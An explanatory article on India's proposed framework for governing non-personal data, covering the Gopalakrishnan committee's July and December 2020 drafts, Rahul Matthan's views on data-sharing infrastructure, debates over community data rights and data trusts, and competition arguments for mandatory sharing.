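# Rahul Matthan and India's Plan to Govern Non-Personal Data

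## What did the Gopalakrishnan committee propose?

Rahul Matthan is an Indian technology lawyer who leads the technology practice at the law firm Trilegal and writes a weekly column on technology, society and the law. People seek his view of Indian data policy because he has helped to make it. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank where he is a senior fellow, says in its profile *Rahul Matthan* that he has served on several government committees, including the one on non-personal data that Kris Gopalakrishnan chaired. He worked on that committee's report as a drafter. The appendix to the revised version, MeitY's *Report by the Committee of Experts on Non-Personal Data Governance Framework* (2020), lists eight members and separately credits Matthan with "Report Preparation".

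Non-personal data is data that does not identify a person, either because it was never about one (such as rainfall data or readings from a factory machine) or because someone has anonymised it. The committee wanted a single national law for such data that would give communities rights over it and require companies to share some of it. India has not passed such a law. *The emerging framework for non-personal data protection in India* (Mishra and Agarwal, 2026) describes a framework that still consists largely of government policies rather than binding legislation.

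### The mandate and the two aims

The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) created the committee on 13 September 2019 to study non-personal data and suggest how the central government might regulate it. The ministry, quoted at the time by the Indian news site The Quint, said that part of the task was "the economic dimension of data". Gopalakrishnan had co-founded the software company Infosys. The other members included senior civil servants, the president of the software industry association NASSCOM, a computer scientist, a technology entrepreneur and Parminder Jeet Singh of IT for Change, a digital policy non-profit.

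According to PRS Legislative Research's *Expert Committee Report on Non-Personal Data Governance Framework*, the committee wanted to regulate non-personal data both to create a sharing system that would tap its economic, social and public value and to deal with the harm its use could cause.

The committee supported data sharing largely as a response to market concentration. In its July report, it argued that a few companies had become monopolies in the absence of regulation and held most of the value, according to Trilegal's *Report by the Committee of Experts on Non-Personal Data Governance Framework* (2020), an unsigned analysis from Matthan's firm that uses the committee's title. The committee thought sharing would benefit start-ups, public services and researchers.

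Harm could arise in two ways. Someone might identify the person behind an anonymised record. A company or government might also use what the data reveals about a group to exploit or discriminate against it, even if no individual is identified. The committee called this second kind collective harm.

The two aims conflict because much of the value comes from combining datasets, and the committee conceded in December that anonymised data is easiest to re-identify when someone holds several datasets.

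### The July report

The committee released its first draft on 12 July 2020 and sorted non-personal data into three categories:

- Public non-personal data is what the government collects or generates, or what comes out of publicly funded work. Anonymised land records and vehicle registrations are examples.
- Community non-personal data is raw or factual data about a group of people, or about things and phenomena connected with them. A municipal corporation or an electric utility holds such data, and so does a telecom, e-commerce or ride-hailing company.
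- Private non-personal data concerns assets and processes that a company itself owns, and includes whatever the company derives by its own effort, such as inferences and algorithms.

The distinction between the last two categories, community and private data, mattered a lot. Raw data that a company gathers from a community counted as community data, while what the company infers from it counted as private. But Trilegal's lawyers pointed out that the categories overlap, since a municipal body's data is both public and community data, and many customer datasets are both community and private data. They called the basic definitions confusing, which seems fair because the category decides who holds the rights.

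The line between personal and non-personal data is also unclear. Mishra and Agarwal note that most digital systems collect the two together. A layperson may learn nothing about anyone from traffic data, but a government or a large company may be able to combine it with other datasets to identify individuals, or at least the groups they belong to.

The committee defined the data principal as the person, community or company that the data is about. The data custodian, the organisation that collects, stores and processes the data, was to act in the principal's best interest. A community cannot sign a request, so a data trustee would exercise its rights. *Member Consultation*, a summary by the Data Security Council of India (DSCI) for its member companies, describes the trustee as the "closest and most appropriate representative body", in practice a central, state or local government agency.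 For instance, the health ministry would be the trustee for citizens' health data.

The July report also proposed a data trust, a set of rules and protocols for holding and sharing a given body of data. This was different from a data trustee. Joshi (2020), in *Non-Personal Data*, interpreted the trust as a pool of data from various sources managed by public authorities. That is looser than a legal trust, in which trustees owe duties to beneficiaries.

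The committee also proposed a category called the "data business", which covered any organisation, including government bodies, that handled data above a certain threshold. A data business would have to disclose its metadata, meaning a description of the data it holds. A start-up could then learn, for example, that carmakers collect road data through their sensors, and combine it with traffic data to find the safest routes. A new regulator, the Non-Personal Data Authority, would write the guidelines and settle disputes.

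Any entity could ask for data for one of three purposes. The sovereign purpose covered national security and legal requirements. The public interest purpose covered policy-making and better services. The economic purpose gave companies the most reason for alarm, because it let one business ask for another's data to make competition fairer.

The committee proposed that applicants get raw or factual data for free, even when a private company had collected it. If a company's processing had added significant value, the price would have to be fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory. The scheme would not cover algorithms or proprietary knowledge.

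A custodian could refuse a request, but the request would then go to the Authority, which would weigh the social, public or economic benefits of sharing. Asked about the government's access, Gopalakrishnan said that any raw data that had to be shared by default would also have to be shared with the government, The Quint reported.

### What changed in December

The committee received more than 1,500 responses and issued a second draft dated 16 December 2020. This draft dropped the three explicit categories, though according to Trilegal's *Revised Report by the Committee of Experts on Non-Personal Data Governance Framework* (2021), also unsigned, the underlying ideas remained. It also dropped the data principal, at least for non-personal data. The committee now reasoned that once data is anonymous, no principal remains, so a community can exercise the rights. It named two rights, one to derive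 value from the data for the community and one to minimise harm to the community.

The committee's main new idea was the high-value dataset, one that benefits the community at large and that a trustee shares as a public good. The qualifying uses include poverty alleviation, urban planning, new jobs and new businesses, and the list ends with "And others", so almost any commercially interesting dataset could probably qualify.

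In July, the committee had wanted the trustee mainly to safeguard a community's interests and advise the Authority. In December, it gave the trustee the much bigger job of building, maintaining and sharing the dataset. The trustee could be a government body or a non-profit. The committee's examples include the state government of Manipur for data on the Meitei language and a citizens' group in Whitefield, Bangalore, for data on solid waste. A prospective trustee would have to show the Authority that it had the capacity for the work and that a minimum number of community bodies were interested. It would owe the community a duty of care. The committee also removed the data trust from its list of roles.

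The committee also became more exact about what a private custodian hands over. In MeitY's December report it distinguished three levels of detail:

- At the raw level, the trustee may have specific fields but never the complete dataset.
- Aggregates, such as daily totals for a locality, are open to sharing.
- Inferences that a private company has drawn from its data are not. (Public bodies must share theirs, except where national security is at stake.)

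The scheme excludes requests that would expose trade secrets or would probably violate the privacy of individuals or groups. The custodian may charge for anonymising, aggregating and sharing the data, but not for collecting it, which the committee treated as an ordinary cost of the custodian's business. The trustee may charge the dataset's users a nominal fee.

The committee thought a company could not refuse to share data by claiming it as property, because Indian law recognises no property right in data as such. Copyright protects the skill and creativity in compiling a database, and the committee argued that extracting a few preset fields would leave that protection intact. It was less sure about trade secrets. It accepted that a secret compilation of data could qualify for protection, but considered this unlikely to stop the state from acquiring the data. That view fits poorly with the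 committee's own exclusion for trade secrets, which a company wishing to refuse would presumably invoke first.

The committee weakened its proposed consent requirement between July and December. The July proposal required a company to get the individual's consent to anonymise personal data and use the result. The December proposal required only notice and a chance to opt out, and opting out would not affect data the company had already anonymised. The committee introduced this change by saying that the risk of re-identification was real and that the individual "needs more protection", which is odd because an opt-out protects the individual less than a consent requirement does.

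According to PRS Legislative Research, the Personal Data Protection Bill of 2019 would have let the central government direct any entity to provide non-personal data for targeting services or making policy. The committee recommended removing such provisions from the bill and covering non-personal data in its own framework, which would separate the two regimes more clearly. Which regime applied would then depend on whether people could be identified from the data. Anonymised data would come back under the personal data bill if someone re-identified the people in it, and datasets that inextricably mixed personal and non-personal data would always remain under that bill.

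The December report allows mandatory data sharing between businesses for a public good purpose, though a quick reading could suggest otherwise. The committee wrote that companies already share data with one another for business purposes and that it made no recommendation on this. It also put compulsory sharing between private entities out of scope, but only "Outside of a Public Good purpose". For a public good purpose, a custodian must supply data for a high-value dataset when the trustee properly asks, and the Authority decides the matter if the custodian refuses. Any organisation registered in India, including a company, may then apply to the trustee for access.

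The committee removed a company's right to demand data from a competitor, but the company can still get that data through a trustee. This route is narrower, since the trustee must ask for specific data for a stated purpose and ensure that the dataset serves the community's interests. But creating new businesses is one of the qualifying uses. The committee foresaw that large foreign-controlled companies registered in India might become disproportionate users of the datasets, and left the Authority to consider what to do about it.

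### A ride-hailing company's trip records

Suppose a ride-hailing company in an Indian city removes the names and phone numbers from its trip records. The records still show each ride's start and end times, locations and fare, and the company has used them to forecast demand. The two drafts treat the records and forecasts as follows.

| | July report | December report |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the rights | The community, as data principal; riders also remain principals of data derived from their personal data | The community; no individual principal remains |
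| Who acts for the community | The closest suitable government agency | A government body or non-profit running a transport dataset |
| Who may ask the company | Any entity with a sovereign, public interest or economic purpose | The trustee, for the public good; government, for sovereign purposes under existing rules |
| What the company must supply | Raw trip data, free; processed data at a fair price | Selected raw fields or aggregates, with processing costs payable |
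| What it may keep back | Algorithms and proprietary knowledge | The complete dataset, its demand forecasts and its trade secrets |

The December version takes more steps. The company tells riders that it may anonymise their data and lets them opt out. If it is large enough, it registers as a data business and discloses the names of the fields it collects, but not their contents, in a directory. A trustee, perhaps the city's Directorate of Urban Land Transport, sees in the directory that the trip data exists. To study traffic, the trustee asks every major ride-hailing platform for start times, end times and locations. How often the platforms must send updates depends on the purpose.

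Suppose a rival start-up wants the same records. Under the July report, it could ask the company directly, citing the need for a level playing field, and go to the Authority if the company refused. Under the December report, it would apply to the trustee and pay at most a nominal charge. It would get no demand forecasts, and no fares because the trustee never asked for them. But the data might cover all the major platforms in the city, which is more than any one of them could have provided.

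The ride records may not be anonymous, even without names. A ride that leaves the same house at the same time every weekday can identify the rider. If it does, the committee's rules put the record back under the personal data bill, so a careful trustee would probably settle for less precise locations or neighbourhood totals.

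## What has Matthan said about the plan, and how would he have data shared?

Matthan helped to prepare the December report and discussed the committee's work on two public panels, but he doesn't argue for or against either draft in any known column, blog post or transcript. His name in the credits is weak evidence of his opinion, since a lawyer who drafts a committee's report writes down what its members have decided. His firm's criticism of the July report is unsigned and may not be his work. He has written and spoken more about how data should move between organisations in general, mostly about personal data.

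### The panels and the pandemic paper

The two panels belonged to a series of five that ran online from November 2020 to February 2021. According to IUDX's *Non-Personal Data for Public Good*, the hosts were the Indian Institute of Science, IIT Bombay and the National Law School in Bangalore. (IUDX is the India Urban Data Exchange, a government-backed platform for sharing city data, and its chief executive was one of the organisers.)

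Matthan's first panel was on governance. IUDX announced that the organisers wanted it to cover how a new framework would fit with existing intellectual property rights and the rules on personal data. The committee discussed both questions in its December report, though nothing shows that the panel prompted this. His second panel, on health data, was about the December report. The organisers asked for the framework's strengths and weaknesses, so Matthan was there to assess a document he had helped to prepare. Some of those involved later wrote a paper drawing on the series, but they presented the views in it as their own and said that the panellists had neither endorsed nor rejected them, so the paper doesn't show what Matthan thinks.

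His closest published remarks from those months are about COVID-19. In *The Privacy Implications of Using Data Technologies in a Pandemic* (2020), published that October, Matthan described what a city could learn from phone companies' call records. A phone leaves a trace each time it contacts a cell tower, so one person's records show a path through the day. Aggregated and anonymised records for a whole city show when people move about most and where they crowd together. Officials could use this data to choose restrictions and later to check whether they had worked. He pointed to earlier uses of such records against cholera in Haiti, Ebola in Sierra Leone and dengue in Pakistan.

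These aggregated records are non-personal data as the committee defines it. Private companies hold them and the public could benefit from them, so a trustee could presumably have requested them as a high-value dataset. But Matthan was writing about an emergency, and someone can find call records useful without wanting a law that forces companies to hand them over.

He was also rather too confident that aggregating data protects privacy. Aarogya Setu, the Indian government's contact-tracing app, predicted local outbreaks by combining users' answers about their health with their locations. Matthan wrote that this needed no personal data. The predictions may not have contained any, but the app had to collect each user's answers and location before anyone could aggregate them.

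### Rules inside the infrastructure

Matthan set out his general approach in his book *The Third Way: India's Revolutionary Approach to Data Governance* (2023) and summarised it that November in an interview with the journalist Kavitha Iyer, *Data Breach Is A Fact Of Life In An Increasingly Digital World* (2023).

The first way, in his scheme, is American, with technology companies making the rules. These companies began with liberal values, but shareholders and foreign governments have pushed them into compromises. The second way is European and relies on regulation. Matthan accepts its aims but thinks that it discourages innovation and that the cost of compliance favours wealthy companies.

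His third way is for regulators to write a minimum set of rules into the technical protocols that companies need in order to connect to a shared system. A company cannot connect without following the rules, but once connected it can build whatever it likes on top. Matthan distinguishes this from Chinese practice on the grounds that the regulator designs the foundations but does not run the services. These shared systems are called digital public infrastructure, or DPI. India's include Aadhaar, its digital identity system, and UPI, its instant payment network.

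Aadhaar is his main example. Its designers allowed organisations only to authenticate a person, by submitting a number and a name and getting back a yes or a no. Letting them search the database for a person would have exposed other people's details. The limit applies to every service that relies on Aadhaar authentication, whether or not its developer cares about privacy.

He would also leave data where it already is. He told Iyer that the core Aadhaar database is the only central store in India's digital public infrastructure. Banks keep financial records and hospitals keep medical ones, and the infrastructure supplies "pipes" between them. A hacker who breaks into one hospital gets that hospital's records but not those of the pharmacy or the laboratory. But a system has to fetch the data each time someone needs it, which takes bandwidth and depends on every holder being online.

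Matthan does not claim that any country, including India, has carried out the idea in its ideal form. In *Artificial data scarcity* (2025), he also says he wants law alongside the technology, as long as legislators state broad principles and avoid prescriptive rules.

### A borrower sends her bank records to a lender

The Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture (DEPA) is India's system for moving a person's data between institutions with that person's consent. It was first used in finance, where companies called account aggregators, licensed by the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, handle the consent. Suppose Meera, who runs a tailoring shop, wants a loan. She has no collateral, but her bank statements show two years of steady takings.

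1. Meera registers with an account aggregator and links her bank account to it, confirming the link with a one-time password from her bank.
2. The lender sends the aggregator a request for consent. It specifies the records the lender wants, the dates they should cover, the purpose, how often the lender will fetch them and how long it will keep them.
3. Meera reads the request in the aggregator's app. If she approves it, the aggregator creates a digitally signed record of her consent that the other institutions' software can read.
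4. The lender asks for the statements under that consent, and the aggregator passes the request to the bank.
5. The bank checks that the signature is genuine and that the consent is still in force. It encrypts the statements so that only the lender can open them, and sends them through the aggregator.
6. The lender decrypts the statements and decides on the loan. Meera can withdraw her consent at any time, which stops further transfers but does not bring back what the lender already has.

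The aggregator carries only encrypted data, so it never sees her takings. The design prevents it from building its own database, much as Aadhaar's design prevents searches.

Account aggregators began operating in September 2021. Almost a year later, in a Carnegie Endowment chapter on India's model of data governance, Matthan (2022) noted that the country still had no comprehensive data protection law. During that period, the technical standard and the central bank's licensing rules governed much of what a general statute would govern elsewhere. This supports his claim that rules can be built into infrastructure, but only for finance, where a strong regulator already had power over nearly everyone involved.

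Lenders may want more than bank statements, particularly for borrowers who deal mostly in cash. In "A DPI for Non-Financial Data", a post in his newsletter Ex Machina on 17 September 2024, Matthan wrote that India's latest digital public infrastructure would give lenders new ways to judge whether a borrower is creditworthy, by giving them access to a growing number of data sources through APIs (standard channels by which one program requests data from another). He was probably referring to the Unified Lending Interface, which the Reserve Bank had named a few weeks earlier and which includes land records.

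The 2024 post applies Matthan's approach to new kinds of personal data and doesn't address non-personal data, the committee's subject. Its title is easy to misread because "non-financial" can be mistaken for "non-personal". For example, a lender considering Meera's loan application wants the record of the land she owns. If her name and other identifying details were removed, the record would count as non-personal data, but the lender couldn't use it to decide on her loan.

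He has since become less confident about connecting institutions' systems directly. In a May 2025 post, Matthan conceded that "system-to-system integration is a non-trivial lift" and turned to verifiable credentials, which he considered far simpler. These are digitally signed documents that a person keeps and shows to whoever needs them. He had already told Iyer about a similar idea, a digital wallet into which patients could pull their health records. Credentials may well be easier to build, but they take him even further from the committee's problem, because individuals don't hold non-personal data such as a city's traffic records.

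### Does he trust technology too much?

Iyer asked Matthan this question. Matthan had argued in the book that well-crafted infrastructure makes it hard for a repressive government to turn a system to other uses, and he replied by stressing the words "well-crafted". He said that governments usually hire vendors, who will build a searchable database because that is quickest, whereas a country that adopted India's identity system would get one that does not allow searches.

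That is a fair answer about searching, but a design limits only what its designers thought to limit. Matthan's own pandemic paper includes an example. Aarogya Setu kept contact data on the user's phone, deleted it after 30 days and uploaded it only if the user tested positive. The app was meant to be voluntary, but during the first lockdowns the government made it compulsory for all employees, then retreated to asking for best efforts. The app's design protected the data on the phone throughout, but it could not stop the government from ordering people to install the app.

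Matthan saw this problem in 2020. He wrote that the state may not impose such a technology unless a law backs it, the need is pressing and the data collection is proportionate, the test India's Supreme Court set in its 2017 judgment on the right to privacy. He looked to the courts for a protection that the software could not give. He told Iyer that the judgment had made the government far more careful, and that officials would not have approved Aarogya Setu without privacy protections. Matthan worked on the app, so he has first-hand knowledge but also some stake in the answer, and he called the evidence anecdotal.

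Iyer's objection about exclusion is harder to answer. She pointed out that people still go without subsidised food because a fingerprint check fails or they have no Aadhaar number. A clerk with a paper list can make an exception for someone she recognises, but she has much less room to do so under a protocol that companies and officials cannot evade.

Matthan replied that about 1.37 billion people now have Aadhaar, that many of the reported cases date from its early years, and that people can authenticate with a one-time password or a QR code instead of a fingerprint. India has 1.1 billion phone connections. This answers part of the objection, but people who depend on rations are probably among the least likely to have a working phone, and an alternative helps only if the ration shop accepts it. Matthan made a similar distinction earlier in the interview, when he said that Aadhaar is interoperable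 by design but that whether the government lets others use it is a separate question.

DEPA has a milder version of the same weakness. If every lender asks for two years of statements, Meera can refuse only by going without a loan. The signed record proves that she agreed, even if she had little choice.

### How much of this would work for non-personal data?

The comparison that follows is an inference from the two designs, and Matthan should not be held to it.

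A DEPA transfer depends on a person's request and consent. When Meera asks for a loan, her consent gives the lender the right to the data. Under the December report, a trustee requests data that a company holds, and the people the data came from take no part in the request. Much non-personal data, such as rain gauge readings, doesn't come from people, so there is no one to ask. Anonymised ride records do come from riders, and the committee would have let them opt out before their data was anonymised. Afterwards, no one can identify a particular rider's trips in order to withdraw them.

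In MeitY's December report, the committee observed that consent under the personal data bill had to be specific and revocable, and that neither condition applies to non-personal data. DEPA relies on both conditions. Meera approves a specific request, and she can revoke her approval.

The intermediaries differ just as much. An account aggregator can do its job without seeing any data, but a trustee has to see the data to choose the fields, combine records from several companies and keep the dataset useful. The people in the data therefore have to trust its competence and honesty in a way that Meera doesn't have to trust her aggregator. Meera can also stop her data from being shared by refusing, whereas if a ride-hailing company refuses, the Non-Personal Data Authority decides.

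Matthan's engineering preferences apply better to the plan, and the committee shared several of them. It wanted every shareable dataset to have an API, distributed storage so that there would be "no single point of leakage", and a log of every request. It also suggested differential privacy, a technique that adds random noise to results so that they reveal almost nothing about whether any one person is in the data. How much of this came from Matthan is unknown, because the committee did not say who drafted which chapter.

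Suppose a city's ride-hailing companies connected their records to an exchange built on the same principle as Aadhaar authentication. A traffic planner could ask how many rides began in a neighbourhood between eight and nine in the morning and receive a slightly noisy count, without receiving any ride records. The companies would keep their complete datasets, as the committee intended, and riders would be safer than if a trustee held copies of their trips.

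But a company could still ask why it should connect to the exchange. A bank shares statements because the customer has asked it to, but no customer has asked for a count of anonymous rides. Someone else must therefore have a right to that count, and the committee proposed to give that right to the community.

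## Can a community hold rights over data, and can a data trust exercise them?

The case for community rights begins with how people produce data. In *Exploring community data rights over non-personal data*, Aniruddh Nigam gives the example of an online marketplace, whose sales records exist only because buyers and sellers traded there. These traders have no say in how the company uses the records. Nigam was a research fellow at the Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy, an Indian legal think tank, and wrote in a personal capacity.

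An outsider can learn from the records of a million sales which goods sell in which towns and at what price, but can learn almost nothing from one. Because the value appears only when someone pools the records, no single buyer can claim much of it, and the buyers and sellers together have a better claim.

Parminder Jeet Singh, who sat on the committee, had already made a fuller case with Anita Gurumurthy, his colleague at IT for Change. Singh and Gurumurthy (2020) argued in *Data Sharing Requires a Data Commons Framework Law* that companies own community data only by habit. On their account, companies collected the data and kept others out, and over time this practice came to work much like property law. The brief came out six months before the July report, which repeats several of its ideas, including custodians, trustees and fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory prices.

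Singh and Gurumurthy would treat community data as a common pool resource, like a pasture or forest that a group manages under shared rules to prevent overuse. The community would hold the main economic rights, but a company might get exclusive use of some data for a limited period as a reward for collecting it.

The comparison with a pasture is imperfect because a cow that eats the grass leaves less for the next cow, while copying a dataset leaves the original intact. In MeitY's December report, the committee itself called data non-rivalrous, meaning that one person's use doesn't reduce what is left for others. Singh and Gurumurthy reply that data is useful only inside working systems, and that a rival can't collect what Google collects without first owning something like Google's search engine. This is a good argument that access is unequal, but it doesn't show that data runs out, so it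 supports community ownership less well than it supports a duty to share.

The committee relied on precedents. Indian law already gives communities rights to benefit from local genetic resources and forests, and non-profit trusts share some of the proceeds of mining with affected areas. The committee extended the argument from a community's genetic data to its health data, and then to data about its social and economic behaviour. One of the five principles it drew from these precedents was that a community must consent before anyone uses its resource, but the committee's own scheme requires only a public consultation and some interest from community bodies.

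Another argument is that data can harm a community without identifying any of its members. *Non-Personal Data Regulation* (Joshi 2020) gives the example of data that maps how a particular community moves across borders, which a government could use to control that movement. Every member would bear the consequences, including people whose data nobody collected, so removing names would not protect them.

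These arguments support different rights. People who help produce data might be entitled to a share of its value, whereas their exposure to harm is a reason to let them stop a particular use. The committee recognised both interests but made one trustee responsible for both, and that trustee's main job is to build and share datasets.

Nigam concedes that the committee gave the phrase "community data rights" almost no substance. He defends it as a demand that the gains of the digital economy be shared more fairly. He argues that lawyers should now ground that demand in established principles such as the public trust doctrine, under which the state holds certain resources for the public.

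### Who belongs to the community?

The committee defined a community broadly, as people who share interests and aims and who deal with one another socially or economically, even if entirely online.

Many datasets concern several groups with different interests. With ride-hailing records, riders may want the locations blurred, drivers may want detailed fares and waiting times so they can bargain with the company, and people living on busy streets may want the traffic sent elsewhere. But the committee allowed only one trustee for each high-value dataset.

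In a response to the July report, Rathi, Nair and colleagues at the Centre for Internet and Society in India asked whether a trustee should protect every group or serve the largest number of people. If the health ministry is the trustee for data on diabetes, for instance, a marginalised group of patients may have interests that the majority doesn't share.

They also pointed out that data analysis creates new groups. Suppose a lender's software finds that people with certain shopping habits and phone use tend to repay late. Those people have never dealt with one another and don't know that the lender has grouped them. They probably wouldn't count as a community under the committee's definition, although they are exposed to the kind of collective harm the committee was worried about.

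The plan is also hard to apply to temporary groups. *Interrogating community, public good and data trusts in NPD V2* (Bawa, 2021) summarises a discussion of the December report in which the technologist Anivar Aravind asked how the plan would include volunteers who gather data for disaster relief. These volunteers have no registered organisation and may disperse within weeks.

Nigam answers that vague boundaries are no reason to abandon community governance. He says Elinor Ostrom, who studied how groups manage shared resources, and Sheila Foster have shown that such governance can be fair and efficient. He wants the law to identify communities more precisely.

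This is a good answer for farmers who pool soil and rainfall data through a producer organisation in their district. They have similar interests and can hold the organisation to account. It is much less convincing for a marketplace's millions of customers. Ostrom's first design principle, which Singh and Gurumurthy list, is to define clear group boundaries.

### Who would represent it?

Rathi and colleagues complained that the July report had no rules for choosing a trustee. A government body could request data and also appoint itself trustee, even though the government is a large user of data and has its own interests. Nigam, who is sympathetic to community rights, thinks the committee wrongly assumed that whatever belongs to the community ultimately belongs to the state.

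The committee partly answered this in December by having the Non-Personal Data Authority vet each prospective trustee and requiring each trustee to set up a complaints process. But it did not describe any way for members to elect or remove a trustee. A community must go through a non-profit organisation to complain to a regulator about harm, whereas Rathi and colleagues had wanted any individual to be able to complain about a trustee.

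One of the committee's examples shows the risk. It suggested an industry body such as NASSCOM as trustee for a skills registry of all IT professionals in India. NASSCOM represents the companies that employ many of those professionals. Employers would like to know where skills are plentiful and therefore cheap, which may not be in the workers' interest.

Singh and Gurumurthy would have the closest unit of government act for communities based on place, through a "legitimately constituted body". An independent National Data Trust with quasi-judicial powers would settle disputes. The case for relying on government has some force, since residents can vote out a city council but not a ride-hailing company's board. It is weaker for a national ministry, because hardly anyone votes based on how the government handles diabetes data.

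Community rights could even give the state more power over individuals. The participants in Bawa's discussion feared that the state might invoke a community's right to genetic data to extract more of it, at the expense of personal privacy. A trustee that is part of the government would be badly placed to object.

### What if someone identifies the people in the data?

Rathi and colleagues cited research indicating that anonymised data may never be completely anonymous. They thought the July report set a lower standard for anonymisation than the personal data bill, which defined it as irreversible.

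The committee accepted the risk of re-identification. In December it told custodians to use the best available anonymisation standards, and made custodians and trustees responsible for preventing harm from re-identification. If the safeguards failed, it might be too late to return the data to the personal data regime. Several start-ups might already have copies, and a company that had identified people would have little reason to report it.

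Defenders of the plan can fairly reply that a trustee could release counts instead of individual records, and that the company holding the original records can already identify its customers. So the objection is more about how a trustee shares data than whether a community should have rights over it.

However, better anonymisation would not help in Joshi's migration example. Someone would have to refuse the request, even if the government wanted the data and refusing made the dataset less useful. Trust law has long dealt with people who must put someone else's interests first.

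### How does a legal trust work?

Suppose Farida transfers a shop to her brother to hold for her young daughter. Farida is the settlor, the person who provides the asset. Her brother is the trustee and her daughter is the beneficiary. The brother legally owns the shop and can lease it, but he must use the rent for the daughter.

He also owes her a duty of loyalty, so he may not profit from his position. Renting the shop to himself cheaply would breach that duty even if he kept perfect accounts. Someone could sue on the girl's behalf, and a court could replace him or make him repay the money.

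A trust over data differs from this in several ways:

- **The asset.** A private trust in India must hold property that can pass to a beneficiary. Rathi and Upadhyay (2023), in *Is that even legal?*, a guide published by the Mozilla Foundation, say it is unclear whether rights over data qualify. A public trust, which can benefit the public at large, faces the same doubt.
- **The settlor.** Farida chose to give up the shop. A ride-hailing company that supplies records under a legal duty has made no such choice, and it keeps the originals. The trustee controls only a copy and can't stop the company from misusing its own.
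- **The beneficiaries.** The brother has one niece to think about. A data trustee might have to be loyal to riders, drivers and residents at once. Trustees often serve several beneficiaries and must treat them impartially, but Rathi and Upadhyay warn that a trustee can't fulfil its duties if the group is too broad.
- **The remedy.** A court can order the return of a shop. It can order people to delete data, but it can't easily find every copy.

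The committee answered companies reluctant to share data by saying that nobody owns data as such. If that is correct, a trustee may have no property to hold on trust, which is awkward for the committee.

The July report's "data trust" was a pool of data with rules for sharing it, and it had few of these features. Joshi noted that the committee did little to settle who the beneficiaries were or what duties a trustee would owe them. Companies could put data into the pool voluntarily, and Rathi and colleagues found it unclear whether the community's trustee had to agree.

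The December report's duty of care is also weaker than a duty of loyalty. NASSCOM could store a skills registry securely and anonymise it well, and still run it for the benefit of employers. The committee added that a trustee must ensure that datasets serve only the community's interests, which is closer to a duty of loyalty, but it gave members little means of enforcing this.

People elsewhere often use the term "data trust" loosely too. The Global Partnership on AI's *Enabling data sharing for social benefit through data trusts* describes practitioners who use different legal frameworks, business models and forms of public participation.

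### The Vidhi Centre's model and the Delhi pilot

Trishi Jindal and Nigam tried to design a stricter version in a position paper of November 2020. Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy's *Data Stewardship for Non-Personal Data in India* summarises their reasoning. They preferred trusts to data exchanges, which give the community too little part in decisions, and to cooperatives, which mainly answer to their own members. But none of the existing Indian legal forms they examined met all their requirements:

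| Legal form | Main difficulty |
|---|---|
| Public trust | The courts have not clearly accepted data as something a trust can hold |
| Registered society | The law is dated, and the structure can raise competition concerns |
| Non-profit company | It owes no enforceable duties directly to the public and allows too little public participation |

They therefore proposed a new law for registering data trusts. A board of trustees would run each trust, with advice from committees of data providers, data users and community members. Some committees would be open to anyone in the community. Each trust would publish its policies and decisions and offer online dispute resolution. An independent public body would supervise the trusts.

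Ordinary community members could enforce the trustees' duties themselves, which addresses much of the criticism of the committee's trustee. The design helps less when the community is divided. Riders and drivers with seats on a committee can argue with each other, but the board still has to choose between them.

How a trust would be funded was an open question. It might rely on contributions, grants or its own revenue, and the paper warned that funding could bias the trust's decisions or let someone monopolise the data. The paper also said that private companies would probably need incentives to keep supplying data, such as tax deductions or easier licensing, whereas the committee preferred to compel them.

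The Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy planned to work with the technology institute IIIT Delhi and the investment firm Omidyar Network India to test the model on urban transport in Delhi. The pilot would cover bus timetables and live bus locations, and might later include auto-rickshaws. It would have a charter, a board with stakeholder committees, a technical platform and binding contracts on how people could use the data.

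Matthan was on the panel that discussed the paper and the pilot on 17 December 2020, the day after the date on the committee's revised report. Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy's *Panel Discussion on ‘Data Trusts for the Public Good’* (2020) lists him beside a World Bank economist, Jindal and others, with the IT ministry's secretary as keynote speaker. The organisers asked how a trust could balance the interests of communities, data users and companies, and how the pilot could protect the community without a special law. The page the Centre later posted for the recording gives the questions and speakers but no written account of the answers, and Matthan's presence on the panel doesn't show what he thought of data trusts.

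The pilot did not create a legal trust. Rathi and Upadhyay reported in 2023 that it had used contracts instead, which might be a step towards one. They thought the approach could be a cost-effective way to share data, and said that the Delhi government had used the pilot's data to improve transport. However, their description of the pilot's governance cites the position paper, so it is weak evidence that the planned board and committees ever operated.

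They also credit the pilot with producing Open Transit Data Delhi, the city's platform for bus data, but the platform is older than the pilot. Srivastava, Jain and colleagues say in *Lessons in Building an Open Transit Data Platform for Delhi, India* (2022) that they built it in 2018 and that it had gained more than a hundred users, including popular passenger apps. The pilot most likely added rules and contracts to a service that already worked, so the platform's success is weak evidence that a trust helps.

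Bus data was also an easy case, because passengers want to know when the bus will arrive and publishing its location puts almost no one at risk. A trust for ride-hailing records would have to deal with divided communities and the risk of re-identification, and it would need data that companies may prefer to keep from their competitors.

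## Would mandatory sharing help competitors and AI developers?

The committee's competition argument was that data favors companies that enter a market early. Their customers generate data, the data improves the service, and the better service attracts more customers. A later entrant may have a better idea but starts with no data. The committee doubted that market forces would overcome this lead, so it wanted the law to give newcomers some of the data.

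Economists call this loop a data-driven network effect, and there is some evidence for it. *Platform Competition and Information Sharing* (Petropoulos, Martens and colleagues, 2023) cites research finding that search engines give better results when they have more data on past searches. It also explains how a company can have exclusive data even though anyone can copy a dataset. For example, when a passenger takes a ride on one platform, only that platform records it.

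### Does India need a new law for this?

Anirudh Burman, then a researcher at the think tank Carnegie India, thought the committee had offered hardly any evidence for its plan. India already had a Competition Commission, and Burman (2020) complained in *Regulations Proposed by Draft Report on Non-Personal Data Need a Relook* that the July report did not explain why existing competition law was inadequate.

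Competition lawyers Hemangini Dadwal and Aakarsh Narula developed this point in BloombergQuint's *Mandatory Sharing Of Non-Personal Data At Odds With Competition Law*. Competition law usually forces a company to share its infrastructure only if the company is dominant and competitors can neither do without the infrastructure nor build their own. The committee's threshold would instead have depended on how much data a business handled, so a fast-growing Indian start-up might have crossed it and had to give data to a bigger rival.

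The lawyers also named companies that had succeeded without an incumbent's data, including TikTok, Zoom and PhonePe. These examples show that a data lead isn't always decisive, but a list of successful companies leaves out any that failed for lack of data. None of the companies they named is a search engine, and the evidence for a data advantage is better in search.

The European Union has since required Google, under the Digital Markets Act, to give competing search engines anonymised data on searches and clicks on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. This duty is much narrower than the committee's plan, since it covers one service of one very large company.

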